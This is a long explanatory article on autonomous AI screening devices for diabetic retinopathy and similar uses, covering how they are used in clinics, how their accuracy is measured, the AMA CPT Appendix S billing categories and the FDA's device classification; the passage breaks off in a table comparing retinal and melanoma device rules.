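# Autonomous AI screening with direct referral to specialists, and who makes the final diagnosis

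## What the devices do, from the camera to the referral

An autonomous screening device is software that interprets a medical image and issues a result without a clinician reading the image. The best-established kind detects diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina, in photographs that a nurse or medical assistant takes at a primary care clinic. A patient whose photographs show enough damage is referred to an eye specialist, and a patient with a clear result returns for new photographs in a year. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first of these devices, IDx-DR, in April 2018. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore, and several competitors have followed.

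### The disease and the yearly examination

High blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The resulting disease is the leading cause of blindness and impaired vision among working-age adults, according to Healthcare Innovation's *FDA permits marketing of artificial intelligence-based device* (2018). Patients notice nothing until the disease is advanced, so *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015) calls early detection by retinal examination crucial.

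*Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (Gavin, 2025) sets out how Scotland's national program grades severity from visible signs in the retina. A few microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls) or small hemorrhages count as mild, and the patient returns for photographs in twelve months. Four or more of the larger "blot" hemorrhages in one half of the retina shorten the wait to six months, and four or more in each half lead to a routine referral to an ophthalmologist (a specialist eye doctor). Once new vessels start to grow, the referral becomes urgent and the patient will probably need laser treatment or another procedure. Graders separately assess the macula, the small area responsible for sharp central vision, because fluid can collect there (diabetic macular edema).

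The American devices' main threshold for referral is "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, the published account of the study behind IDx-DR's authorization, defines this as level 35 or higher on a standard research scale (the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study scale), or diabetic macular edema, in at least one eye. Screening programs can choose different thresholds. Scotland rescreens patients with a few cotton wool spots (pale patches of damaged nerve fiber) after a year. An American device would probably refer the same patients, since level 35 is not much more severe than microaneurysms alone.

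Leading medical societies recommend a yearly eye examination for people with diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, but many don't go. Malvina Eydelman, the FDA's head of ophthalmic devices, said when the agency authorized IDx-DR that about 50% do not see their eye doctor yearly, in remarks printed by the trade magazine Retinal Physician. AEYE Health, which sells a competing device, puts the share above 60% in its press release *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026). Grayson Armstrong, an ophthalmologist at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, gave 88% in an October 2026 talk about screening in Massachusetts, reported by Bonavitacola (2026) in *AAO 2026*. These estimates almost certainly don't measure the same thing. Patients are partly responsible for missed examinations, but Hanhart, Celi and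 colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, also point to a shortage of ophthalmologists and to physicians who never make the referral.

### Who reads the images when software does not

In the traditional examination, an eye doctor widens the patient's pupils with drops and looks into the eye. With photography, the person who examines the retina no longer has to be with the patient. *Teleophthalmology and retina* traces this change to Stockholm in 1990, where mobile teams photographed patients at health centers and ophthalmologists analyzed the pictures afterwards. The incidence of blindness there fell by 45%. The countries of the United Kingdom then built the largest national programs on the same model, with technicians taking the photographs and graders reading them elsewhere. In 2010, for the first time in 50 years, diabetic retinopathy was no longer the main cause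 of new blindness registrations in the UK.

Most of those graders are not doctors. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, mature European programs usually have trained non-medical graders read every set of images, a second grader review the positive or uncertain ones, and an ophthalmologist settle disagreements and complex cases. In a country with such a program, the alternative to the software is a trained grader whose colleagues check the work. In much of the United States, the realistic alternative is an appointment that the patient may not keep, or a remote reading service that returns results later.

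### One visit with IDx-DR

The FDA's public decision summary, *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (full text hosted by the consultancy Innolitics), gives enough detail to follow a patient through the clinic. Suppose a 58-year-old woman who has had type 2 diabetes for ten years sees her family doctor for a routine check. She qualifies because the device is authorized only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

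A medical assistant seats her at a Topcon NW400, a tabletop camera and the only model the 2018 authorization covers. The assistant needs no background in eye care. Operators in the trial had to attest that they had never photographed an eye, then took one four-hour course on taking the pictures, improving poor ones and submitting them. The assistant takes two pictures of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one centered on the macula.

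A program on the clinic's computer sends the four images to a server in a data center, where software checks whether the images are good enough and whether they show more than mild retinopathy. The software uses only the images, not the patient's blood sugar, her age or anything she has said about her eyesight. The FDA summary for a later version, also on Innolitics, states that the analysis requires no other information.

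If the pictures are too poor, the assistant gets feedback on their quality and takes them again, using drops to widen the pupil if necessary. About 65% of the trial's participants needed only one attempt, but roughly 20% needed three retries, and nearly a quarter needed the drops before the software could return a result.

If the images are usable, the clinic gets one of two results, which Retinal Physician quotes as "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". The positive result doesn't grade severity, so a patient just over the threshold gets the same result as one close to losing sight. The label calls for immediate referral in both cases.

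Some patients get neither answer because their images are too poor for the software to classify, which is called an ungradable result. In the trial, 10 of the 38 participants whose images remained insufficient had more than mild retinopathy, about the same proportion as among everyone else. The label therefore requires an immediate retest or a referral. If the software still cannot produce a result after drops, the patient should see an eye care provider, because a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy may be causing the poor images.

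The share of examinations that produce no result varies widely. In the IDx-DR trial, only about 4% of participants got no result. Bonavitacola reports that Armstrong's group installed AI cameras in 20 primary care clinics and ran just over 4,000 examinations. The images were good enough for a decision in 72% of them, and the rate of positive results was 18%. AEYE Health reports results for 245 of 256 patients at an Israeli endocrinology clinic, where one novice operator with an hour's training took the images without drops. That figure was published by the seller and comes from a specialist clinic using a particular automated camera, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what a typical practice should expect.

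For the referral, the IDx-DR label calls for a physician to review the result and advise the patient to see an eye care provider. Newer installations automate more of this. AEYE Health (2026) describes a link between its device and Epic, a widely used electronic record system: the clinician orders the test from the patient's chart, a nurse or assistant takes one picture per eye, the result appears in the record within seconds, and a positive result automatically alerts the ophthalmology department. The patient still needs an appointment, but the specialist learns of the patient without anyone in the primary care clinic having to write a referral letter.

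A negative result from IDx-DR applies only to diabetic retinopathy. The device does not screen for glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk, and the label directs them to an eye care provider for that. When the FDA weighed the danger of missed retinopathy, it reasoned that repeat screenings would catch some of the missed cases, since the disease progresses slowly, and that annual eye examinations would catch others. But Eydelman remarked that about half of patients skip the annual visit. Patients who use the device because they never see an eye doctor are the least likely to have a missed case caught at an annual examination.

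### Four numbers and a reference standard

Measuring a device's accuracy requires a reference standard, the best available determination of who has the disease. In the IDx-DR trial, a professional photographer took a second, more extensive set of pictures through widened pupils, and also took a scan showing the retina in cross-section. Three experienced readers at a specialist reading center graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the device's output.

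Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that the device flags, and specificity is the share of people without it that the device clears. As an invented example, suppose a device scores 90% on both and two clinics each test 100 patients. The disease is present in 10 patients at the first clinic and 30 at the second, which treats people with poorly controlled diabetes.

| | 10 of 100 have the disease | 30 of 100 have the disease |
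|---|---|---|
| Has the disease, flagged | 9 | 27 |
| Has the disease, missed | 1 | 3 |
| No disease, cleared | 81 | 63 |
| No disease, flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Positive results that are correct | 9 of 18 (50%) | 27 of 34 (79%) |
| Negative results that are correct | 81 of 82 (99%) | 63 of 66 (95%) |

The last two rows are the positive and negative predictive values. They give the chance that a positive or negative result is correct, which is what the patient and her doctor want to know. They change with how common the disease is, even when the device stays the same. At the first clinic, about half of the patients referred have the disease. IDx-DR's study deliberately recruited people with high blood sugar, and about 24% of those analyzed had the disease, so its positive predictive value of 73% would drop in a clinic where the disease is less common.

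The table also leaves out patients whose images were ungradable, so a device can have excellent figures on all four measures and still give no result for a quarter of the people it screens.

### From cervical slides to handheld cameras

Hanhart and colleagues call IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, but whether that is right depends on what one counts, because a machine was clearing medical images without human review twenty years earlier. That machine, NeoPath's AutoPap, read Pap smears, which are slides of cervical cells that laboratories check for cancer and its precursors. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record shows that the agency first approved AutoPap in September 1995, for quality control. *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides* confirms that as of December 1997 laboratories could use it only to recheck smears a person had already read as negative.

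That changed on May 5, 1998, when the FDA approved AutoPap to do the initial screening and set aside up to 25% of successfully processed slides as "requiring no further review", according to the approval reproduced in beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*. Human screeners read the rest, as Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported at the time, and AutoPap could not be used on slides that the laboratory had marked as high risk. CAP Today's *How Pap test automation is playing out* describes a laboratory at the health system Kaiser that archived about 20% of its slides without a human screener looking at them. AutoPap is therefore a precedent for half of what the retinal devices do, since it could clear a slide but could not call one positive and refer the patient.

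Scotland's eye program works the same way. Before adopting automated grading, it asked for a large test, which Fleming, Goatman and colleagues carried out and reported in *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy* (2010). According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the test covered 78,601 images, and the software looked for microaneurysms and dot hemorrhages and assessed image quality. The autograder was introduced nationally in 2012, according to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020). It sets aside the patients at lowest risk, about 40%, for recall in one or two years, and human graders read all the other images. Twice a year, it is also tested on up to 100 images, using the same grading test as the human staff.

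A newer kind of software may do more of the work than the current software. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, by Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, estimates that people would need to grade about 44% of screening episodes if the program used such software, trained on its own archive.

IDx-DR was therefore new in 2018 in giving both answers, including the one that sends a patient to a specialist. The FDA cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in November 2022, the latter according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. In 2024 it cleared a version of AEYE-DS that works with a handheld camera, which Retinal Physician reported as the first of its kind. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a 2023 study of Digital Diagnostics' LumineticsGo, which also uses a handheld camera.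 It pairs the company's software with a cheaper camera and takes one image per eye instead of two. The newest device, iPredict-DR from the New York company iHealthScreen, received clearance in 2026. The company says any minimally skilled health worker can operate it, according to Fierce Biotech.

Progress has been less even outside eye screening. Some English hospitals have used software that assesses close-up photographs of skin lesions and can discharge patients whose lesions look harmless. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has accepted software in place of a human reader when chest X-rays are used to screen people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. A radiologist still normally interprets mammograms, while researchers test whether software could clear the lowest-risk ones alone. Cervical screening, where AutoPap started, also has newer software, but the FDA describes Hologic's Genius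 system as assisting the person who reviews the slide.

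## What makes a screening device autonomous

Most people in medicine call a device "autonomous" if it gives results on images that no person has looked at, as IDx-DR and AutoPap both did. Some definitions are stricter. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, a paper by Abramoff, Tobey and Char that IDx-DR's maker hosts on its website, reserves the word for systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Under that definition, a company could change whether its software is autonomous just by accepting or refusing liability. In the United States, the definition with the most practical effect comes from a billing manual.

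### Who interprets and reports

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that American clinicians use to report their services and insurers use to pay for them. A CPT code describes a physician's work. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) lists the factors used to value that work: time, technical skill, physical and mental effort, judgment, and stress from the risk to the patient. It isn't obvious how to apply these factors when software does the work, so in September 2021 the CPT Editorial Panel, which decides on new codes, accepted a classification of "work done by machines". It took effect in January 2022 as Appendix S.

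The version in the 2025 code book, the American Medical Association's *Appendix S* (2025), has three categories:

- Assistive software detects relevant data and leaves the analysis to the physician. Frank and colleagues give the example of computer-aided detection, in which software draws the physician's attention to something on a scan that might otherwise go unnoticed.
- Augmentative software analyzes or measures something. The appendix's example is an estimate of how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow.
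- Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches conclusions without a physician's "concurrent" involvement. The example is retinal imaging, code 92229.

Software is autonomous if no physician or other qualified professional has to interpret its output and write a report. Under code 92229, the software's result is the report, whereas a cardiologist who receives the blood-flow estimate still has to work out what it means for the patient and report a conclusion.

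Whether software passes this test does not depend on its underlying technology or its accuracy. The appendix deliberately leaves "AI" undefined, and Frank and colleagues accept that "expert systems", which do not use machine learning, may qualify. A mammogram program that issued its own reports would be autonomous even if it were mediocre, but an excellent one is not autonomous if a radiologist must interpret and report its findings.

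The word "concurrent" means that a doctor can still be involved before and after the analysis. A family doctor may order the retinal test and read the result afterwards, but the test still counts as autonomous because the doctor takes no part in producing the result from the photographs.

The autonomous category has three levels, based on what happens after the software reaches its conclusion. Suppose a woman's photographs show more than mild retinopathy. With Level I software, her doctor gets a recommendation and must act on it before anything else happens. Level II software would start the referral and alert the doctor, who could override it. Level III software would also start the referral, but the doctor would have to take the initiative to stop it. IDx-DR, used as its 2018 label describes, seems to fit Level I, because a physician reviews the result and advises the patient to see an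 eye care provider.

Frank and colleagues also summarize the levels in a table, which doesn't quite match their definitions. In the table, software at every level interprets, software at the upper two levels also recommends, and only Level III software acts. But they describe Level I software as offering options for diagnosis or management, which is hard to distinguish from recommending.

### From "automated" to "autonomous"

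The panel created code 92229 for retinal examinations at the point of care before the taxonomy in Appendix S existed. The code set had no precedent for such a service, and the panel called the analysis "automated". In February 2022, a month after Appendix S took effect, the panel replaced that word with "autonomous".

Frank and colleagues explain why "automated," the panel's first choice, was a poor term. It suggests a more efficient workflow, and a step that runs automatically on every image may not be a separate service, since nobody may have decided that the particular patient needed it. Their example is software that calculates three-dimensional volumes for every chest CT scan entering a hospital's image archive. The calculation has proven useful for only some of those patients, so an insurer could reasonably refuse to pay for it in the others.

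Calling a device "autonomous" is a stronger claim than calling it "automated", because it means the software does the interpreting that a physician would otherwise have done. A blood pressure cuff that inflates by itself is automated, but a person still decides whether the reading calls for treatment. The new wording didn't change the retinal device, but it gave its seller a better case for payment. Frank and colleagues list Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, among their affiliations, so at least one of them had a commercial interest in the change they were explaining. The distinction still seems sound, since software can run automatically without interpreting anything.

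### What changes in January 2027

The panel accepted a revision of Appendix S at its May 2026 meeting. The American Medical Association's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026) gives January 2027 as the effective date and describes the revision as "clarifying the definitions". According to the association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the revision was needed because applicants and reviewers were unsure of the boundaries between categories, particularly between assistive and augmentative software, and physicians wanted to know when they had to interpret and report the output and when it was sufficient without their interpretation.

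As the American Medical Association says, the new *CPT Appendix S* keeps the core structure of the 2025 text, with three categories and three levels of autonomy. But some of the definitions have changed.

| | 2025 text | Text effective January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysis or conclusions | Provides relevant data without deriving a score, index or classification, and without interpreting it |
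| Augmentative | Analyzes or quantifies data; a physician must interpret and report | Derives a measure that differs in kind from the input and goes beyond adding, averaging or measuring |
| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches conclusions without concurrent physician involvement | Derives a measure and interprets it without concurrent physician involvement; should establish a definitive diagnosis, or recommend or start specific management |
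| Level I | Offers options that a physician must act to implement | Makes recommendations that a physician must judge and then implement or reject |
| Level II | Initiates options, with an alert or a chance to override | Recommends management and gives a reasonable chance to stop the action before it happens |
| Level III | Initiates management; a physician must take the initiative to contest it | Starts management automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes; a physician must oversee and review performance |

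The most important change for screening devices is that it is now harder to qualify as autonomous. Under the 2025 text, an autonomous program's conclusion could be a "characterization of data", such as the likelihood of disease, that would help to establish a diagnosis. The new text lists "likelihood of", "suggestive of" and "risk for" among the phrases that assistive outputs may contain. A program that reported an 85% likelihood of retinopathy, with no clinician looking at the photographs, could reasonably be called autonomous under the old wording but probably not under the new, unless it also gives a diagnosis or recommends what to do.

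The retinal devices should still qualify, because each result comes with a specific recommended next step. It is less clear that they "establish a definitive diagnosis", since an eye specialist still has to examine anyone who tests positive. Under the new text, it is also essential to report "derived parameters", defined as quantitative or categorical outputs. A positive or negative result is categorical, so it seems to be enough on its own.

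The test for augmentative software has also changed. In the 2025 text, augmentative software "requires" a physician's interpretation and report. The new definition drops that sentence and says that existing codes typically cover the physician's work, for example when a risk score becomes one element of an office visit. Software now falls outside the autonomous category because its output lacks an independent interpretation or conclusion. The two tests will usually give the same result, but they could differ on a score that no physician formally interprets or reports, which failed the old definition of augmentative and can satisfy the new one.

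At Level II, a physician must now have the chance to override the software before it acts. The old wording left open whether a physician might learn of a referral only after the software had sent it. At Level III, the new text requires a review of performance, typically over several interventions, to see whether treatment is meeting its goals. This requirement suits software that repeatedly adjusts a drug dose much better than it suits a yearly eye test. The new text also clears up the confusion over Level I by stating explicitly that software at that level makes recommendations.

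"Software output(s)" also replaces "machine" throughout. "Clinically meaningful", which Frank and colleagues had tied to the judgment of a prudent physician, now requires documentation that the output contributes to managing patients. "Automated", which the panel removed from code 92229, is now defined as the algorithm's work in getting from input to output.

According to the AMA, the code set had one AI-classified code in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43 in all. Autonomous software doesn't seem to account for much of the recent growth. In the summary of its May 2026 meeting, the panel describes new codes for analyzing pancreatic, breast and prostate cancer tissue as "augmentative" and no new code as autonomous. The panel also rejected an application for algorithmic classification of digital Pap tests, the kind of test AutoPap screened, but gave no reason in the summary.

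### Scales based on risk and on the patient's route

Appendix S sorts services for billing, so it barely addresses risk. In 2020, Bitterman and colleagues proposed a scale that starts from risk. Their group's short statement, *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, argues that a system's intended degree of autonomy is critical to assessing its risk, and that nobody had defined the range of autonomy with enough nuance.

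The levels of autonomy used for medical AI are borrowed from self-driving cars. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists them as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. According to *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, such levels should depend on who monitors and responds to events, whether there is a backup if the software fails, and the setting in which the software works. The same article puts IDx-DR at the top level, full automation.

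These questions bring out differences that the AMA's categories miss. For example, a program that looks for retinopathy and one that looks for bleeding in the brain would both count as autonomous for billing if they interpreted images without a physician. But a missed case of retinopathy might still be caught in next year's photographs, while a patient with a missed hemorrhage could die within a day.

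The analogy with cars is weaker than it looks, because a driver can watch the road and take the wheel, while a screening result arrives all at once and can only be checked afterwards or accepted unchecked. *When Doctors and AI Interact* raises a different objection, that it is hard to call an algorithm autonomous when it depends on the many people who contributed to its instructions. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't help distinguish one device from another, because people wrote the software for devices at every level of the scale.

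Poschkamp, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Rerouting Eye Care*, classify the patient's route to the specialist, with the software as one stop along the way. They compare eye care in the United Kingdom and Germany using four pathways:

- In pathway A, an ophthalmologist examines the patient in person, perhaps with software in the background.
- In pathway B, a human grader or a remote clinician assesses the patient first and decides whether an ophthalmologist is necessary.
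- In pathway C, software makes the initial assessment, and a grader or remote clinician reviews it before the patient reaches the ophthalmologist.
- In pathway D, software alone decides which patients go on to in-person care.

The same software can belong in different pathways, depending on who stands between it and the specialist. IDx-DR in an American primary care clinic belongs in pathway D. A retinal program that a German ophthalmologist uses during an examination belongs in pathway A. If an optician's shop ran the program and sent every image to a remote grader, it would belong in pathway C.

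Some opticians in both countries sell retinal scans from which software estimates the customer's risk of heart disease without needing anyone to read the image. Poschkamp and colleagues place these in pathway D, but they note that the German services have no clearly defined arrangements for referring a high-risk customer to a family doctor, a cardiologist or anyone else. They want developers to state whether a tool is for fully autonomous screening, partly automated support or help with grading, and whoever runs the service to define what should happen after each result.

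### Devices that strain the definitions

A retinal device is autonomous under Appendix S even if a clinician must still arrange the referral, because nobody interprets the photographs. The clinician's part in the referral affects only the level of autonomy. That level is harder to determine when a clinic connects the device to its record system. In the installation that AEYE Health describes, a positive result automatically alerts the ophthalmology department. If the record system also booked an appointment unless the doctor canceled it in time, the arrangement would look like Level II. If the appointment went ahead without that pause, it would look like Level III. The level can therefore depend on how a clinic has set up its other software, even when the device gives the same two results, which makes it awkward to assign a level to the product itself.

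Stroke software can alert a specialist directly without being autonomous under Appendix S. For example, a program might check a brain scan for signs of a blocked artery and alert a stroke specialist, who opens the scan and reads it. The software is not autonomous because the specialist interprets the scan and reports the findings. An alert that a scan is "suggestive of" a blockage would even match the new description of assistive software. Yet the program brings the patient to a specialist's attention without waiting for anyone's approval, which the 2018 version of IDx-DR could not do.

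A false alert takes a few minutes of the specialist's time. If the program misses a stroke, another doctor will still read the scan in the usual order, though perhaps too late to help as much. It is reasonable to treat this software as less risky than software that replaces the reader, but "assistive" is an odd word for software that can change which patients a hospital attends to first. The CPT panel hasn't settled the matter. Its May 2026 agenda included an application titled "AI Cerebrovascular Triage," but the summary lists it as withdrawn.

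Scotland's grading software shows a flaw in the pathway scheme. Poschkamp and colleagues place it in pathway C, which they define as one where "every case is seen by a human". But in Scotland, no human grader looks at the images of patients whom the software clears. They also put the filtering software that England is now validating in pathway C, yet call it "fully autonomous". They may mean that a human sees every case that goes on to an ophthalmologist, which would be accurate, since no Scottish patient is sent to the eye hospital based on the software's result alone. But that reading leaves out the patients whom the software clears, who depend on it most.

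The Scottish software fits two pathways, depending on the result. For patients without signs of disease it works as in pathway D, and for everyone else a human grader decides, as in pathway C. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose a general version of this arrangement, in which software acts alone on patients who meet defined criteria and supports a clinician on the rest. They argue that this could perform better than existing ways of combining people and software, and could save clinicians time. A legal article, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, has a similar middle category of "partially automated" systems, which make the medical decision but request human input in certain cases. Appendix S has no such category. Its 2027 text classifies software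 by its outputs, so one could perhaps call the Scottish program autonomous when it clears a patient and less than autonomous when it passes the images on.

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European certification for a device of the same kind in mammography. The software, certified in Class IIb (one of the EU's legal risk classes), can report a clearly normal screening mammogram without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining examinations. Vara calls this a world first for breast imaging. European regulators had already approved ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays by itself, according to *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*.

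The certification permits use only in organized screening programs, and Vara itself says that these programs will not adopt the software "tomorrow". The main published evidence also concerns a different use. As The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out, the large German study that Vara cites tested software that supported radiologists who were still reading the images. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed. The study is decent evidence that the software can recognize suspicious mammograms, but it doesn't show how many cancers would be missed if nobody read the mammograms that the software classified as normal.

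Vara addresses that worry with a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if those figures fall outside set limits. On a scale like Bitterman and colleagues', this counts in the software's favor, because the software is monitored and has a backup. But the system monitors only a site's overall figures. It may reveal that the software has begun to miss too many cancers, but too late for a woman whose cancer the software has already reported as normal, because no human checks her result in that round of screening.

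### Reading the image and acting on the result

Asking separately who reads the image and who acts on the result clears up much of the confusion. Who reads the image can also depend on whether it is normal or abnormal.

| | Who reads images that the software finds normal | Who reads the others before the patient sees a specialist | What happens to an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, as its 2018 label describes | Nobody | Nobody | A physician advises the patient to see an eye care provider |
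| AEYE-DS, linked to the clinic's records | Nobody | Nobody | The system alerts the ophthalmology department; the patient still needs an appointment |
| Stroke alert | A doctor | The specialist, on receiving the alert | The software calls the specialist, who decides on treatment |
| Scottish grading software | Nobody, for the lowest-risk patients | A human grader | The grader's finding determines the referral |
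| Vara's autonomous triage | Nobody, if clearly normal | At least one radiologist | The radiologist's reading determines what follows |

The AMA classifies software as autonomous mostly by whether it interprets the data without a physician, regardless of who then carries out the recommendation. The three levels within this category concern acting on that interpretation. Poschkamp and colleagues' pathways concern the interpretation itself, specifically whether a person looks at the case after the software and before the ophthalmologist. Bitterman and colleagues' scale covers both interpretation and action, since monitoring and backup can apply to the result or to what people do with it. Abramoff and colleagues add the separate question of who is liable.

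This is why the same device can be at the top of one scale and the bottom of another. IDx-DR is fully automated on the scale derived from cars, because no clinician helps produce its result. It seems to be only Level I under Appendix S, because the referral waits for a physician. A buyer who takes "fully autonomous" to mean that the referral also happens without a physician would be mistaken.

The levels also fit positive results much better than negative ones. A positive result from IDx-DR has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas after a negative result the patient is advised to return in twelve months, and for most of that time nobody has to do anything. The doctor can overrule a negative result, for instance because the patient complains of blurred vision, but has to take the initiative to do so, which is how the AMA's 2025 text describes Level III. So a device that is at Level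 I for the patients it refers comes close to Level III for the patients it clears, who are the majority.

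## How regulators classify the devices

Billing categories depend on who interprets the image, but the FDA classifies devices by how much regulation they need. The results can look backwards, as when retinal software that works alone entered Class II, the middle class, in 2018, while devices that only advise a dermatologist about a suspicious mole stayed in Class III, the strictest, until April 2026.

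### The three classes and the De Novo route

Class I covers simple products such as elastic bandages and examination gloves (FDA, 2022). Their makers have basic duties, called general controls, such as registering with the FDA and following good manufacturing practice, and most can start selling without an FDA review. Class II devices, such as endoscopes, must also meet special controls, requirements the FDA writes for one type of device. Most need clearance through a "510(k)" submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Class III devices, such as breast implants, typically need premarket approval, for which the maker usually has to prove safety and effectiveness with data from its own device.

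The legal test for Class III has two parts. First, the device must support life, be of substantial importance in preventing impaired health, or potentially pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Second, the FDA must lack the information to write special controls that would make the device reasonably safe and effective. A risky device that the agency understands well can therefore be in Class II, so the classes do not simply correspond to low, medium and high risk.

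A new device can also be in Class III just because the FDA hasn't classified it yet. Any type of device that was not on the market before May 28, 1976 starts there automatically, according to the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* in the Federal Register. It stays there unless the FDA reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to a predicate that doesn't need premarket approval.

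A company whose device has no predicate can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to put it directly into Class I or II. If the FDA agrees, it defines a new device type and writes the special controls, and competitors can then use the first device as their predicate. Data from a single device can be enough for the FDA to do this. In June 2026, for example, the FDA published an order placing in Class II a type of machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiology images (FDA, 2026).

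IDx-DR took this route. The company's request is dated January 12, 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later, according to the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The agency didn't publish the resulting rule in the Federal Register until January 2022, but competitors could get clearance before then, as EyeArt did in 2020.

### The rule for retinal software

Section 886.1100 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, found in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, covers prescription software that uses an "adaptive algorithm" to evaluate images of the eye "for diagnostic screening", and places it in Class II. The definition doesn't mention diabetes, so software for another retinal disease could also fall under it if it had its own evidence. "Prescription" means a company may sell the device only to a physician or on a physician's order.

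"Adaptive" is a confusing word here. In its 2026 order on skin devices, the FDA used it for algorithms that keep learning while doctors use them. IDx-DR doesn't appear to do that, because the decision summary describes future improvements as changes the company will make under a written protocol. "Diagnostic screening" is also an odd pairing, since screening normally picks out the people who need a diagnosis. The FDA seems to have wanted a term for software that reports disease without a physician's help but leaves the follow-up to someone else.

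There are six special controls:

1. The company must analyze what could go wrong with the software and document how it deals with each hazard. The documents must describe the algorithms fully, set minimum specifications for the camera, cover cybersecurity, and explain how the system handles failures that could put a wrong result in a patient's report. IDx-DR, for instance, needs images of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.
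2. The company must test the device on patients under realistic conditions and report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals (the range within which the true figure probably lies). It can't treat several images from one patient as if they came from several patients unless it can justify doing so. It must also measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. IDx had three operators photograph 24 people ten times each on two cameras, and 23 of the 24 got the same result every time.
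3. The company must provide a training program on taking and processing good images.
4. It must test whether the training works. IDx's target was that people who had never photographed an eye could get four usable images from at least 80% of patients.
5. It must write a protocol stating how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For IDx-DR, a change of that size means a new 510(k) submission before the new version goes on sale.
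6. The label must explain how to use the device, what it reports and how it performed, including the kind of patients and clinics in the study. It must also carry three warnings about results. The device is not for finding other diseases, it does not treat the disease it finds, and it provides "a screening diagnosis only", so it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up care.

That last warning applies to negative results as well as positive ones, and it bears directly on who makes the final diagnosis.

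The rule sets no minimum accuracy, even though the software works alone. IDx-DR had to reach 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in its trial, but those thresholds are not in the rule. The rule also doesn't require a study after the device goes on sale, or separate results for different age or ethnic groups, although IDx did look for differences between such groups.

### Melanoma aids for dermatologists

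Two skin devices had a much harder time getting through FDA review. MelaFind, approved in 2011, photographs a mole in ten wavelengths of light and scores how disorganized its structure looks. Nevisense, approved in 2017, passes a weak electrical current through the skin and scores how abnormal the tissue seems. Both help a dermatologist decide whether to biopsy a suspicious mole, which means cutting out a sample for laboratory testing. Neither is for moles that are obviously melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, because those need a biopsy regardless of the score.

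MelaFind and Nevisense catch nearly all melanomas but raise many false alarms. The FDA reports a sensitivity of 98.3% and a specificity of 10.6% for MelaFind, which means it correctly identified only about one in ten harmless moles as harmless. Dermatologists in the same study did worse, with a specificity of 5.5%. Nevisense had a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 34.4%.

The FDA decided that the devices could move to Class II after reviewing Class III products as part of its priorities for 2014 and 2015. It formally proposed the move in June 2022 and took it to an advisory panel the next month. Most panel members thought the agency needed more information about how the devices performed in real-world use, and several opposed the move outright. The FDA still reclassified the devices, in an order published in March 2026 that took effect on April 24.

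Its case rested partly on experience. Besides the MelaFind application and published research, it had searched its databases of malfunctions, injuries and recalls. One database had no reports about either device, and another had a single entry, which was about something else. The only recall involved about 65 MelaFind units and was over an unapproved software change. The scarcity of reports is weak evidence of safety. There may have been few reports because few devices were in use, if the 65 recalled units are any guide. A missed melanoma is also hard to trace to one reading taken months earlier.

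The FDA also argued that doctors would use the devices only to supplement their own judgment. It contrasted this with "standalone use, which would present greater risks". Some commenters wanted the order to cover general screening or triage, and the agency replied that it would need more data first. It also refused to include general practitioners, saying that choosing which moles to test takes a trained eye.

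The special controls in the Federal Register order are stricter in several respects than the ones for retinal software:

| | Retinal software (886.1100) | Melanoma aids for trained physicians (878.1820) |
|---|---|---|
| What the device examines | Retinal images, for screening | A lesion that a doctor already finds suspicious |
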